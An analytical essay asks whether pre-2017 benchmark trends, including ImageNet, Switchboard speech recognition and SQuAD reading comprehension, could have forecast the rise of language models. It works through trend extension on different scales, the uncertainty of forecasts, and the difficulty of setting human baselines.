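# Whether benchmark trends before 2017 could have anticipated the progress of language models

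## What a forecaster had to foresee, and how a benchmark trend is extended

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. On an image benchmark, for instance, they count how often a program correctly names the main object in thousands of photographs. The best published scores on one benchmark, in date order, form a benchmark series. By the end of 2016, such series existed for image recognition, speech transcription, reading comprehension, translation and next-word prediction, and a forecaster could draw a line through one of them and extend it.

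Language models assign probabilities to the next word or character of a text. A fair test of whether benchmark trends could have anticipated their progress must use only information that was public by the cut-off date, 31 December 2016. Such a test is a hindcast, a forecast made now from the data of an earlier date so that it can be checked against what happened. Hindcasting predates its use on AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) followed the rule "pretend we don't know the future" by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from the early part of each record and comparing the forecasts with the later part.

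In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, a neural network design in which every position in a passage can draw directly on every other. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, combined it with pretraining, training a model to predict large amounts of text before applying it to a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) managed some tasks zero-shot, from an instruction alone, though often badly. GPT-3 (2020) managed many more few-shot, from an instruction and a handful of examples, and Gwern Branwen stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that its abilities came from learning on raw data. ChatGPT brought a model of this line to the general public in November 2022. By September 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1, a model for coding and multi-step knowledge work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That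 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

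### Three things to foresee

A trend line could have caught some parts of that history and missed others, so it helps to take the parts separately.

The simplest thing a forecaster had to foresee was higher scores on tests that already existed in 2016. A hindcast gives a date for reaching a particular score, which can be compared with the date a system actually reached it. But a correct date may have no bearing on language models. If a forecaster had correctly predicted the month in which an image test would be solved, trend extension would have worked for that test, but the rise of GPT-3 would have been just as surprising.

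Researchers also measure the quality of next-word prediction itself. They use perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, or bits per character, the average information needed to encode each character of a text given the model's predictions. Lower is better for both. Perplexity can be converted to bits per character. A perplexity of 64 corresponds to log₂ 64 = 6 bits per word, and dividing by the average number of characters per word (counting the space) gives bits per character. Researchers published such figures well before 2017, so a forecaster had a series to extend.

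The last is a single system that can perform, on request, many tasks it was not built for. This is what most people mean when they say that language models surprised them. In 2016 a research group typically built or trained a separate system for each benchmark, so extending the trend in those systems' scores gives the expected score of the next specialized system, not the arrival of a general one.

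A good forecast of perplexity is not necessarily a good forecast of general ability, even though GPT-3 acquired its range of abilities by predicting text. A 2021 forum debate, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, addressed this distinction. One participant plotted results on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the ordinary trend. Gwern replied that the trend was beside the point, because nobody could have used it to predict how well a model would have to predict text before it began to learn from examples in its prompt or write usable programs. The first participant objected that people do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks, that the relation is often close to linear, and that sharp jumps would probably turn out to be exceptions. Both can be right, because even a smooth relation has to be measured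 on models that exist, and before 2017 nobody had a large pretrained model on which to measure it.

### Extending a series

To extend a benchmark trend, a forecaster chooses a series of scores, a start date for the data, a scale for plotting them, and a curve. The forecaster then reads off when the curve crosses a threshold. A common threshold is the human baseline, the score people obtain on the same benchmark under stated conditions.

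The scale matters more than one might expect. Write *a* for accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Raw accuracy is just *a*. Log error is ln(1 − *a*), and on this scale a constant yearly percentage fall in the error rate appears as a straight line. Log-odds is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and a straight line there becomes an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when converted back to accuracy: slow near zero, fast in the middle, slow again near 100%. If *g* stands for the chosen scale, and the first and latest scores lie *T* years apart, the line through them reaches a threshold *a*\* after a further

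$$\tau = T\,\frac{g(a^*) - g(a_{\text{latest}})}{g(a_{\text{latest}}) - g(a_{\text{first}})}$$

years.

Take an invented benchmark on which the best accuracy was 60% at the end of 2013, 66% a year later, then 71%, then 76% at the end of 2016. In raw accuracy the gain averages 5.3 points a year. In log error the same scores amount to a fall in the error rate of about 16% a year. Extended from the last score, the lines give these dates:

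| Threshold | Line in raw accuracy | Line in log-odds | Line in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | August 2019 | March 2021 | February 2022 |
| 95% | July 2020 | March 2024 | March 2026 |
| 99% | April 2021 | October 2030 | August 2035 |

The dates the three lines give for reaching 95% differ by almost six years, and those for 99% by fourteen. All three lines pass within a percentage point of the two middle scores, so the forecaster can hardly choose between them from the data. The forecaster does have a reason from outside the data to distrust the raw line, because it passes 100% in the middle of 2021. The other two scales, log-odds and log error, nearly coincide close to 100% but differ in the middle of the range. Between 60% and 76%, a system's log-odds rise faster than its log error falls. A straight line in log-odds continues at that faster pace near 100%, where it implies that error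 falls by 22% a year, compared with 16% for the line in log error.

Sigmoids and straight lines also fit real data about equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares a sigmoid with a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, both fitted to a large set of modern benchmark scores. The sigmoid explained 86.4% of the variance and the clipped line 86.8%. Even a curve that fits past scores well can predict later ones badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a sigmoid closely matched a model's accuracy on a sentence-completion test over the first 80,000 steps of training, but overshot the score at 1.4 million steps by about 11 points. That forecast was over training steps rather than years, but extending a sigmoid from its early part poses the same difficulty in both cases.

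The choice of start date can distort the forecast just as much. Suppose the invented benchmark had also existed in 2012, with a best score of 59%, so that the first year brought almost no progress. Including that point moves the predicted date of reaching 95% from March 2026 to September 2028 if the trend is fitted to log error, and from July 2020 to June 2021 if it is fitted to raw accuracy. Whether to include it depends on whether the slow year belongs to the same process as the faster ones, which is a judgement about the technology.

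Scores at the extremes are the least informative. On a very hard test systems may score near chance for years, a floor effect, which leaves no slope to extend. At the other end a benchmark saturates: top scores sit so near the ceiling, or so near each other, that it no longer separates systems. (Researchers draw the line for saturation in different places.)

How much error should a forecaster have expected? Farmer and Lafond offered a way to say so, and it was public a year before the cut-off date. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change. Its error variance at a horizon of τ years, with *m* past yearly changes to estimate the drift from, is

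$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where *K* is the size of a typical shock. The τ comes from future shocks and the τ²/*m* from not knowing the true drift. For the invented series, with three yearly changes and a horizon of nine years, three quarters of the variance comes from the uncertain drift. Farmer and Lafond worked with series that were often only 15 or 20 points long, which they already considered short, and pooled all 53 technologies to check the formula. They found that trends do sometimes break, though rarely enough that forecasting still worked. All their series were unit costs, however. A cost can keep halving without reaching a natural end, and accuracy cannot keep rising, so carrying the method over to log error is an extra step that they did not test.

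*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark scores can be predicted. It sorted 38 language models by release date, fitted a sigmoid to the earlier models' scores and predicted the best scores among the later ones on six benchmarks. Predictions from the release date alone were off by about 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when the paper first forecast a general ability score, computed from the models' results on many tests, and then converted it into a score on the test in question. A forecaster in 2016 could have fitted the sigmoid, which is an old tool. The second method would have been much harder to use, because it requires results from the same systems on many of the same tests, and systems built for one benchmark mostly had not been tested on others.

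When a harder version replaces a test, the new scores do not simply continue the old ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models on a knowledge test, MMLU, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the newer test were the old one shifted by a constant amount, the slope between the two sets of scores would be 1. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw accuracy and 1.98 in logarithms of accuracy. Whether the two tests can form one series therefore depends on the scale, and the estimates are imprecise because they come from only six models.

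Hindsight also enters through the choice of series. *Hindcast* (2026) describes a way of testing language models as forecasters that keeps out later information by letting the model search only an archive frozen at the date of the question. A person can't shut out later knowledge this way. Anyone who now chooses the Penn Treebank for a hindcast already knows that next-word prediction turned out to be important, and Gwern made much the same complaint about the benchmark's popularity in the 2021 debate. A partial remedy is to use a list of series that somebody drew up at the time.

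### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection

*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), from the digital-rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), is the fullest such list. It is a public notebook of results from across the field that others could correct and extend. Eckersley and Nasser merged several older collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables of computer vision results, Gabriel Synnaeve's tables of speech recognition results, and Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six domains, and took the rest from research papers. EFF wanted to know the ratio of hype to real progress, mainly to tell which kinds of AI would soon need attention in law and policy. Eckersley and Nasser decline to estimate when general AI will arrive in the project's notes.

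Their scheme has three levels. A problem is an important category of task that a system might learn, such as translation, and it can contain subproblems. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a benchmark. A measurement is one system's score on a metric at a particular time. Eckersley and Nasser count 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements in a copy saved in 2017. The metrics cover board and video games, image recognition, questions about images, speech, translation, reading comprehension, text prediction, chatbot contests and the writing of short programs. A later version adds school science exams.

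They marked 61 of the 129 metrics as solved, but 46 of those were Atari video games. Only six of the 41 metrics with a language tag were marked solved, five in speech recognition and one a set of simple synthetic reading exercises. They had no metric for 34 of the 57 problems, and no measurements for their one entry on a single system that could solve everything separate systems had already solved.

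Someone who wants to use the collection for a hindcast has to clean it first. It appeared in June 2017, so its latest entries fall after the cut-off date and must be removed. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to date each result by the first version of the paper that reported it, but admitted that they had not checked this carefully for their first hundred or so entries. They also included good results that were not records. A forecaster who wants the best published scores must remove these, using the rule of Pimpale and colleagues, which keeps a result only if no earlier system scored higher. On CIFAR-10, a test of small photographs in ten classes, the best score listed is 96.53%, from Benjamin Graham's *Fractional Max-Pooling*, which the collection dates to February 2015. None of the 24 results dated between then and the end of 2016 beats it, so the series of records is flat for almost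 two years. The series also vary widely in length. The one for handwritten digits goes back to 2002, whereas one of those for reading comprehension covers only eight weeks before the cut-off date.

A second record from the same year, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), combined technical scores with figures on conference attendance and investment. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that discussions of AI were in many ways "flying blind" for lack of data. Both records came out after the cut-off at the end of 2016, so a forecaster at that time would have had to assemble the series from papers and from the scattered lists that EFF later merged.

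## ImageNet and speech recognition: the longest and smoothest series

By the end of 2016, two of the series that Eckersley and Nasser collected showed several years of large and fairly steady gains. One came from the ImageNet contest, in which programs named the objects in photographs. The other came from Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations that programs transcribed. Neither measures what a language model can do, but a forecaster extending trends should have had the best chance of success with these two.

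### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), on a subset covering 1,000 categories. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then tested it on at least 100,000 others. Each photograph has one label but may show several things. For example, a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. The organisers therefore let a program name five categories for each photograph and counted an error only if none matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs with such an error.

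| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 28% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | 25% |

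The errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from Eckersley and Nasser. For 2014, Eckersley and Nasser list 7.4%, which is the error of the runner-up, Oxford. The test set has so many photographs that chance hardly affects the ranking. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2014 winner's error between 6.4% and 6.9% with 99.9% confidence. The first two years are a little less comparable with the rest because the organisers changed some categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests.

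The jump of 2012 came from one entry, the Toronto team's deep convolutional neural network. This kind of network learns small visual filters and applies them across the whole image. The team trained theirs, which had 60 million adjustable parameters, on graphics processors. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Without the Toronto entry, 2012 would have seemed to show no progress. Two years later, almost every team used convolutional networks.

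This could not have been predicted from the 2010 and 2011 scores. A forecaster who assumed that the error rate would keep falling by 9% a year, as it had from 2010 to 2011, would have expected it to reach 16.4% in 2016, but the Toronto team reached that rate in 2012.

### Extending the ImageNet line

After 2012 a forecaster could do much better, at least for a while. A straight line through the 2012 and 2014 scores, in log error, reaches 5.1% in March 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues had just published that figure as the human baseline. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94% that February, the first published result below the baseline.

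The human baseline was shaky because it came from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, at roughly a minute each. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also warned that its result on this dataset did not show that machines were better than people at object recognition in general.

The table below gives forecasts from four choices of data. Each forecast uses a line through the first and last scores of the period, in log error.

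| Scores used | Yearly fall in error | Forecast for 2017 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 9% | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| 2012–2015 | 40% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2012–2016 | 35% | 1.95% | 0.54% |
| 2010–2016 | 31% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The winning error in 2017 was 2.25%, so the line through 2012–2016 was off by 0.3 percentage points. If Farmer and Lafond's formula carries over to log error, that is within one standard deviation of the forecast, a range of about 1.5% to 2.5%. A line fitted to raw accuracy would have done worse, since it passes 100% before the 2017 contest.

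Despite the close match, progress slowed after 2015. The error fell by 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015, then by 16% in 2016 and 25% in 2017. A forecast made at the end of 2015 would have put the 2017 error at 1.3%, a little over half the actual figure. The later forecast came close because it included the 2016 score, which already reflected the slowdown and so raised the predicted error.

The prediction for 2020 can't be checked against a contest score because the organisers ended the contest in 2017. By then, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it had essentially served its purpose as a benchmark. Researchers went on reporting results on an older set of validation photographs, and some trained on extra data, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the contest's. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) described the later improvements as gradual.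 Researchers would have had to cut the error by 38% a year to get from 2.25% to the predicted 0.54% in three years. At the average pace of the last two contests, about 21% a year, the error in 2020 would have been 1.1%.

The line is also likely to fail somewhere near 1%, because some test photographs have wrong labels or contain several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found about five with a wrong label, or 0.3%. At a total error of 0.54%, wrong labels could account for more than half of the errors. When a photograph contains several objects, even five guesses may miss the one that was labelled. The more practised of the two people got 12 of the 1,500 photographs wrong this way. Together, these two problems would make a careful person fail on roughly 1.1% of the sample even if they recognised every object. A program may get below that by learning which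 object labellers tend to pick, but below about 1%, a falling error increasingly measures agreement with the labellers.

Progress on older image tests had already stalled at low error rates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, no later entry in Eckersley and Nasser's list beats the 0.21% error from June 2013.

### Was image recognition slowing down?

The ImageNet series looked straight when plotted as log error, but its raw accuracy appeared to level off by 2016. The winning accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points in 2014, 3.1 in 2015 and only 0.6 in 2016. Accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the errors disappear. A survey of AI progress from January 2017 concluded that ImageNet progress was levelling off, and its author retracted that conclusion in February. The author also replotted six other image benchmarks in log error, and several of them looked straight too, with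 MNIST as a possible exception. The revised view was that more computing power should keep producing steady but not accelerating gains on narrow tasks, at least for some time.

The correction to the scale was right, and a forecaster could have made it before the cut-off because it needed no new data. It matters most for 2015, when the gain in accuracy shrank but the error rate fell by a larger proportion than in any other year. The 2016 slowdown appears on both scales, but one weak year is little evidence of a new trend, and a forecaster could reasonably have treated it as noise.

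### Switchboard and the claim of human parity

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a system inserts, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. On Switchboard, Eckersley and Nasser record error rates of 16.1% in August 2011, 11.5% two years later, 8.0% in May 2015, 6.9% in April 2016 and 5.8% in December 2016. The first result already comes from a deep neural network, so the series begins after speech recognition had made the change that AlexNet brought to image recognition, and it shows no comparable jump.

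From the first of these scores to the last, the error fell by 17.5% a year, half the pace of ImageNet. The trend line gives 5.5% for March 2017, which matches the error IBM reported that month. For May 2021 it gives 2.5%, but the best published error was still 4.3% in 2022. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) announced a new record in May 2021, in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, and judged that it had practically reached the limit of the benchmark.

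The 5.8% came from Microsoft, which claimed its system had reached human parity. The usual estimate of human error had been 4%, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, could trace it only to a "personal communication". They measured human error themselves by adding the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm. The firm's transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

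IBM objected within months. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, asked three transcribers to work more carefully and had a fourth check the results. The best of the three had an error of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's own system. By these figures, the system was close to human accuracy on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, so a system could have learned their voices.

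Both measurements seem sound, but one shows how well transcribers do in an ordinary working week, and the other shows how well they can do with time and checking. The choice of baseline changes the forecast date for parity, because the same line reaches 5.9% in November 2016, 5.1% in August 2017, and the old figure of 4% in late 2018.

Errors in the test also mattered more here than on ImageNet. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a professional linguist correct the reference transcripts, and they changed some of the scoring rules. These changes reduced the record system's error from the published 4.3% to 2.3%. Most of the corrections were needed because a script had expanded every contraction in the reference, turning "I'm" into "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. Under the new scoring, the system clearly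 beat the commercial human transcription services that Faria and colleagues tested, the best of which had an error of 4.3%.

The corrected 2.3% does not show that the forecast of 2.5% for 2021 succeeded, because the forecast line runs through uncorrected scores. The same corrections would presumably have lowered the 2016 scores too, and with them the forecast. A better reading is that part of the measured error could never have been removed by improving the systems. Once that part makes up about half of the total, the error cannot keep falling by a constant percentage for long.

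### From perception to language

Within a few years, deep learning had transformed both speech and image recognition, even though the two fields had long used different methods. A forecaster could have reasoned by analogy that it would probably transform language processing too.

There was decent evidence for this in 2016, because methods had already moved from one field to another. Microsoft's speech recogniser used versions of the Oxford network and ResNet, both built for ImageNet. It also used language models, including recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. These networks helped choose the most likely of several candidate transcripts, and Xiong and colleagues noted that they appeared to outperform older models based on counts of short word sequences. The researchers trained some of the networks first on a mixture of conversation and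 general text such as web pages, and then on conversation alone. This resembles the pretraining that later produced GPT and BERT, although the aim here was only to transcribe telephone calls.

Image recognition results similarly suggested that learning one task could help with another. In the 2014 contest, a team from Amsterdam also entered the harder task of finding every object in a scene. Its score rose from 32.0 to 35.4 out of 100 when it added training photographs from the naming task. The gain was modest, and both tasks used the same kinds of photograph.

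A sceptic could answer that perception was a special case. ImageNet supplied over a million photographs, each with one right answer, and IBM's speech system learned from nearly 2,000 hours of transcribed speech. Nobody had a comparable set of right answers for summarising an argument or holding a conversation. Transcription also tests less than it may seem to. IBM's system and its best human transcriber both often confused "was" with "is", and getting nearly every word right does not show that a program follows the conversation. IBM's much weaker results on CallHome, where the training data fitted the test less well, suggested that the gains might not extend far beyond speech like that in the training data.

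The sceptic could also point to the kinds of mistakes machines made. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors, and none of the human errors, to small or thin objects. A person who sees a few barely visible feathers near somebody's hand can infer a quill, because people know what hands usually hold. Using language constantly requires this kind of background knowledge, and the falling ImageNet error did not show whether machines were acquiring it.

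On the evidence of 2016, the analogy was a good reason to expect neural networks to raise scores on language tests, as they had already begun to do in translation. But earlier scores had given no sign of the 2012 jump, so a forecaster expecting a similar jump in language could not use the ImageNet trend to predict when it would come. The analogy was also misleading about the method, since ImageNet's success suggested that progress in language would require a huge labelled dataset of its own. The sceptic was right that no such dataset existed for most uses of language. Both arguments left out the fact that a system predicting text needs no labeller, because the next word of any document is the right answer.

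## Reading comprehension, science exams and translation: rising scores on short series

Several research groups tried to build a large dataset with known answers for reading comprehension, as ImageNet had done for image recognition. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, cited ImageNet as an example of a dataset that had driven a field forward. They wrote that earlier reading tests were either well made but too small for modern methods, or large but partly artificial. At the end of 2016, the main reading tests were between six months and a little over three years old. Scores on some had risen steeply, but a forecaster had very little history to work from.

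### The reading tests

In each test, a program reads a passage and answers a question about it. MCTest (2013) has 660 short stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. Paid workers wrote the stories for the level of a seven-year-old. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) reports that more than half of MCTest's questions require information from several sentences. But 2,640 questions are too few to train a large neural network, and the best systems still relied heavily on hand-designed features.

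In 2015 DeepMind got around this shortage by generating questions automatically. The news sites CNN and Daily Mail publish bullet-point summaries with their articles. DeepMind's researchers removed a name from a bullet point, and the program had to find the missing name in the article. This gave them about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 880,000 from the Daily Mail. They also replaced every name with a numbered marker. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reprints an item about a television host who allegedly struck a producer. The program must complete "producer _____ will not press charges against ent212", and the answer is the marker ent193.

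The markers were meant to stop a program from answering without the article, by using general knowledge or a language model's estimate of which word was likely. That was sensible in a test of reading, but it also meant that the scores could not measure the kind of knowledge that later language models learned from text.

In the Children's Book Test, a program reads twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book and fills in a word missing from the twenty-first. An ordinary language model that used only the nearby words could already supply missing verbs and prepositions. Names and common nouns were harder because the clue was often further back in the passage.

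Facebook's bAbI (2015) is a set of 20 kinds of artificial reasoning exercise. In one, John is in the playground, Bob is in the office, John picks up the football and Bob goes to the kitchen. The program should work out that the football is in the playground. The exercises use a vocabulary of only 100 to 200 words.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in June 2016. Paid workers wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Researchers report two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match a person's answer word for word, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the program's words that belong to the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's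 words that the program found, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the correct answer is "within a cloud" and a program answers "cloud", *P* is 1, *R* is ½ (because the scoring ignores articles) and F1 is 67%.

Apart from the first SQuAD figure, which comes from the test's own paper, the scores below are from Eckersley and Nasser.

| Test | First score | Best score by the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest, 160 stories | 69.2% (October 2013) | 75.3% (July 2015) |
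| MCTest, 500 stories | 63.3% (October 2013) | 71.0% (March 2016) |
| CNN | 63.8% (June 2015) | 77.9% (December 2016) |
| Daily Mail | 69.0% (June 2015) | 80.9% (December 2016) |
| Children's Book Test, names | 71.0% (March 2016) | 74.9% (December 2016) |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 68.9% (March 2016) | 71.9% (December 2016) |
| bAbI, 10,000 training examples per task | 93.3% (February 2015) | 99.7% (December 2016) |
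| bAbI, 1,000 training examples per task | 86.1% (March 2015) | 93.6% (June 2015) |
| SQuAD, F1 | 51.0% (June 2016) | 81.3% (December 2016) |

Several of these series are of limited use for forecasting. Scores on the larger bAbI set started so near the ceiling that they had little room to rise. On CNN, almost all of the rise came in the first year, since a system had already reached 77.4% by June 2016. Only SQuAD gave forecasters both a steep climb that had not obviously stopped and a human score for comparison.

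### Extending the SQuAD line

Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 86.8 F1, and Stanford's leaderboard for submitted systems later used 91.2. The forecasts below are based on a line through the first and last scores of each period, with 100 minus F1 as the error rate. The June score comes from the baseline that Rajpurkar and colleagues built, a logistic regression on hand-designed features. The August score, 70.7, comes from one of the first neural networks on the leaderboard.

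| Scores used | Scale | Date for 86.8 | Date for 91.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2016 | Raw F1 | January 2017 | February 2017 |
| June–December 2016 | Log error | February 2017 | May 2017 |
| August–December 2016 | Raw F1 | February 2017 | March 2017 |
| August–December 2016 | Log error | March 2017 | June 2017 |
| What happened | | November 2017 | September 2018 |

Every line gives dates that are much too early. Even the best is eight months early for the first threshold and fifteen months early for the second. The lines in raw F1 also pass 100 before the end of June 2017. The December score may not belong in the series, because Stanford's leaderboard dates the same result to 24 January 2017, after the cut-off. Leaving it out makes the forecasts worse, since the last record is then 80.4, from 1 November, and the log-error line from August reaches 86.8 in the first days of January.

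Part of the reason is that researchers tend to make easy gains when they first apply existing methods to a new test. Between August and December the error fell at an annual rate of 78%, and over the next 21 months it fell by about 37% a year. In the same paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that the gap between their baseline and human performance had more than halved within months, and that they expected the rest to be harder to close.

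One line, drawn in log error through only the last two records (80.4 on 1 November and 81.3 on 13 December), gives nearly the right answer, reaching 86.8 in November 2017 and 91.2 in November 2018. But nobody should have trusted it, because it rests on less than one point of progress over six weeks. Eckersley and Nasser date the earlier record three days later, and that difference alone moves the second forecast by seven weeks.

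With so short a record, a forecaster would have done better to use the rate of improvement from a benchmark with a longer one. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, when three and a half months of data are used to forecast 21 months ahead, about six sevenths of the forecast's variance comes from not knowing the underlying rate. ImageNet's error had been falling by 35% a year since 2012. Applied to SQuAD from December 2016, that rate gives October 2017 for a score of 86.8 and September 2018 for 91.2, which is very close to what happened. Switchboard's rate of 17.5% a year gives October 2018 and November 2020. The SQuAD scores gave a forecaster no basis for choosing between the two rates, so the forecast for each threshold should have been a range from the earlier date to the later one. SQuAD scores reached the first threshold within its range and the second at the early edge of its range.

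### Four dates for human parity

The human score for SQuAD was no more certain than those for ImageNet and Switchboard. At least three people had answered each question in the evaluation sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one of these answers as the human attempt and graded it against the others. This gave 86.8 on the test questions but 90.5 on the development questions. Most disagreements were about how much to include in the answer, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) later judged that this procedure had probably underestimated human accuracy because it scored a single person's answers.

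*NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test that November, used a different method to measure human performance on SQuAD and reported an F1 of only 80.7. Machines reached that score in December 2016. They passed 86.8 F1 in November 2017, the leaderboard's human score for exact match in January 2018, and its human F1 of 91.2 in September 2018. The date of parity therefore varies by 21 months depending on the human score used, which is more than the error of most of the forecasts above.

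The January result got the most attention. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reported an exact match score of 82.44 against 82.304 for humans, a difference of about a seventh of a percentage point. One of Alibaba's chief scientists called it a milestone "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". On F1, the system was more than two points below humans. The leaderboard also lists a Microsoft system with a slightly higher exact match score, dated two days earlier than Alibaba's.

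### What the scores measured

Three studies suggest that a forecaster who predicted the SQuAD date exactly would still have learned little about machines' ability to read, at least for the systems of 2016 and 2017.

Chen and colleagues first drew 100 questions at random from CNN and sorted them by hand according to what a reader would need to do to answer them. In 13, the words around the gap also appeared around the answer in the article. Another 41 restated a single sentence from the article, and 19 could be solved from a partial clue such as an overlapping word. Only two required the reader to combine several sentences. They judged the remaining 25 unanswerable or too hard for a person to answer with confidence, eight of them because the software that inserted the numbered markers had made a mistake.

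Their own neural network answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly, including 69 of the 73 that needed at most one sentence of the article. They concluded that systems were already close to the highest achievable score and seemed unlikely to get the last 20% of the questions right. A much simpler program, which ranked the names in the article using features such as how often each appeared, scored 67.9% on the full test, better than any of DeepMind's original neural networks.

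The CNN scores from June 2015 to December 2016, extended in log error, reach 90% in April 2019. But if a quarter of the questions have no usable answer, a program could reach 90% only by luck. That estimate comes from a small sample, and sampling error alone would allow the unanswerable share to be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. A program can also sometimes guess right. Even so, scores barely rose after June 2016, which fits what Chen and colleagues found and published that same month. A forecaster could have known by the cut-off that the trend was about to flatten.

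SQuAD had fewer bad questions, but most of its questions did not require much reasoning either. Rajpurkar and colleagues classified 192 of them and found that 14% required combining several sentences and 9% required world knowledge. Their simple baseline already picked the right sentence 79% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in choosing which words of the sentence to return, so a good part of the rise in scores from 51 to 81 could have come from choosing those words better.

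Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this more directly. They added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph and checked whether the system's answer changed. A program wrote the sentence by replacing names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, generating a fake answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a strong system correctly answered John Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

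Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 on 1,000 questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the score most. People's scores also fell under this procedure, from 92.6 to 79.5, mainly because five attempts gave them more chances to make a mistake. In the fairer comparison, which used one added sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems' average fell to about 47.

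Still, the systems had made some real progress. The logistic regression from 2016 scored 50.4 on the ordinary questions and 23.2 on the altered ones. The system that did best on the ordinary questions scored 81.1 on those and 39.4 on the altered ones. Its lead over the logistic regression shrank from 31 points to 16 when the distracting sentences were added. On these figures, about half of the apparent improvement was robust, and the rest depended on the paragraph containing nothing that merely looked like an answer.

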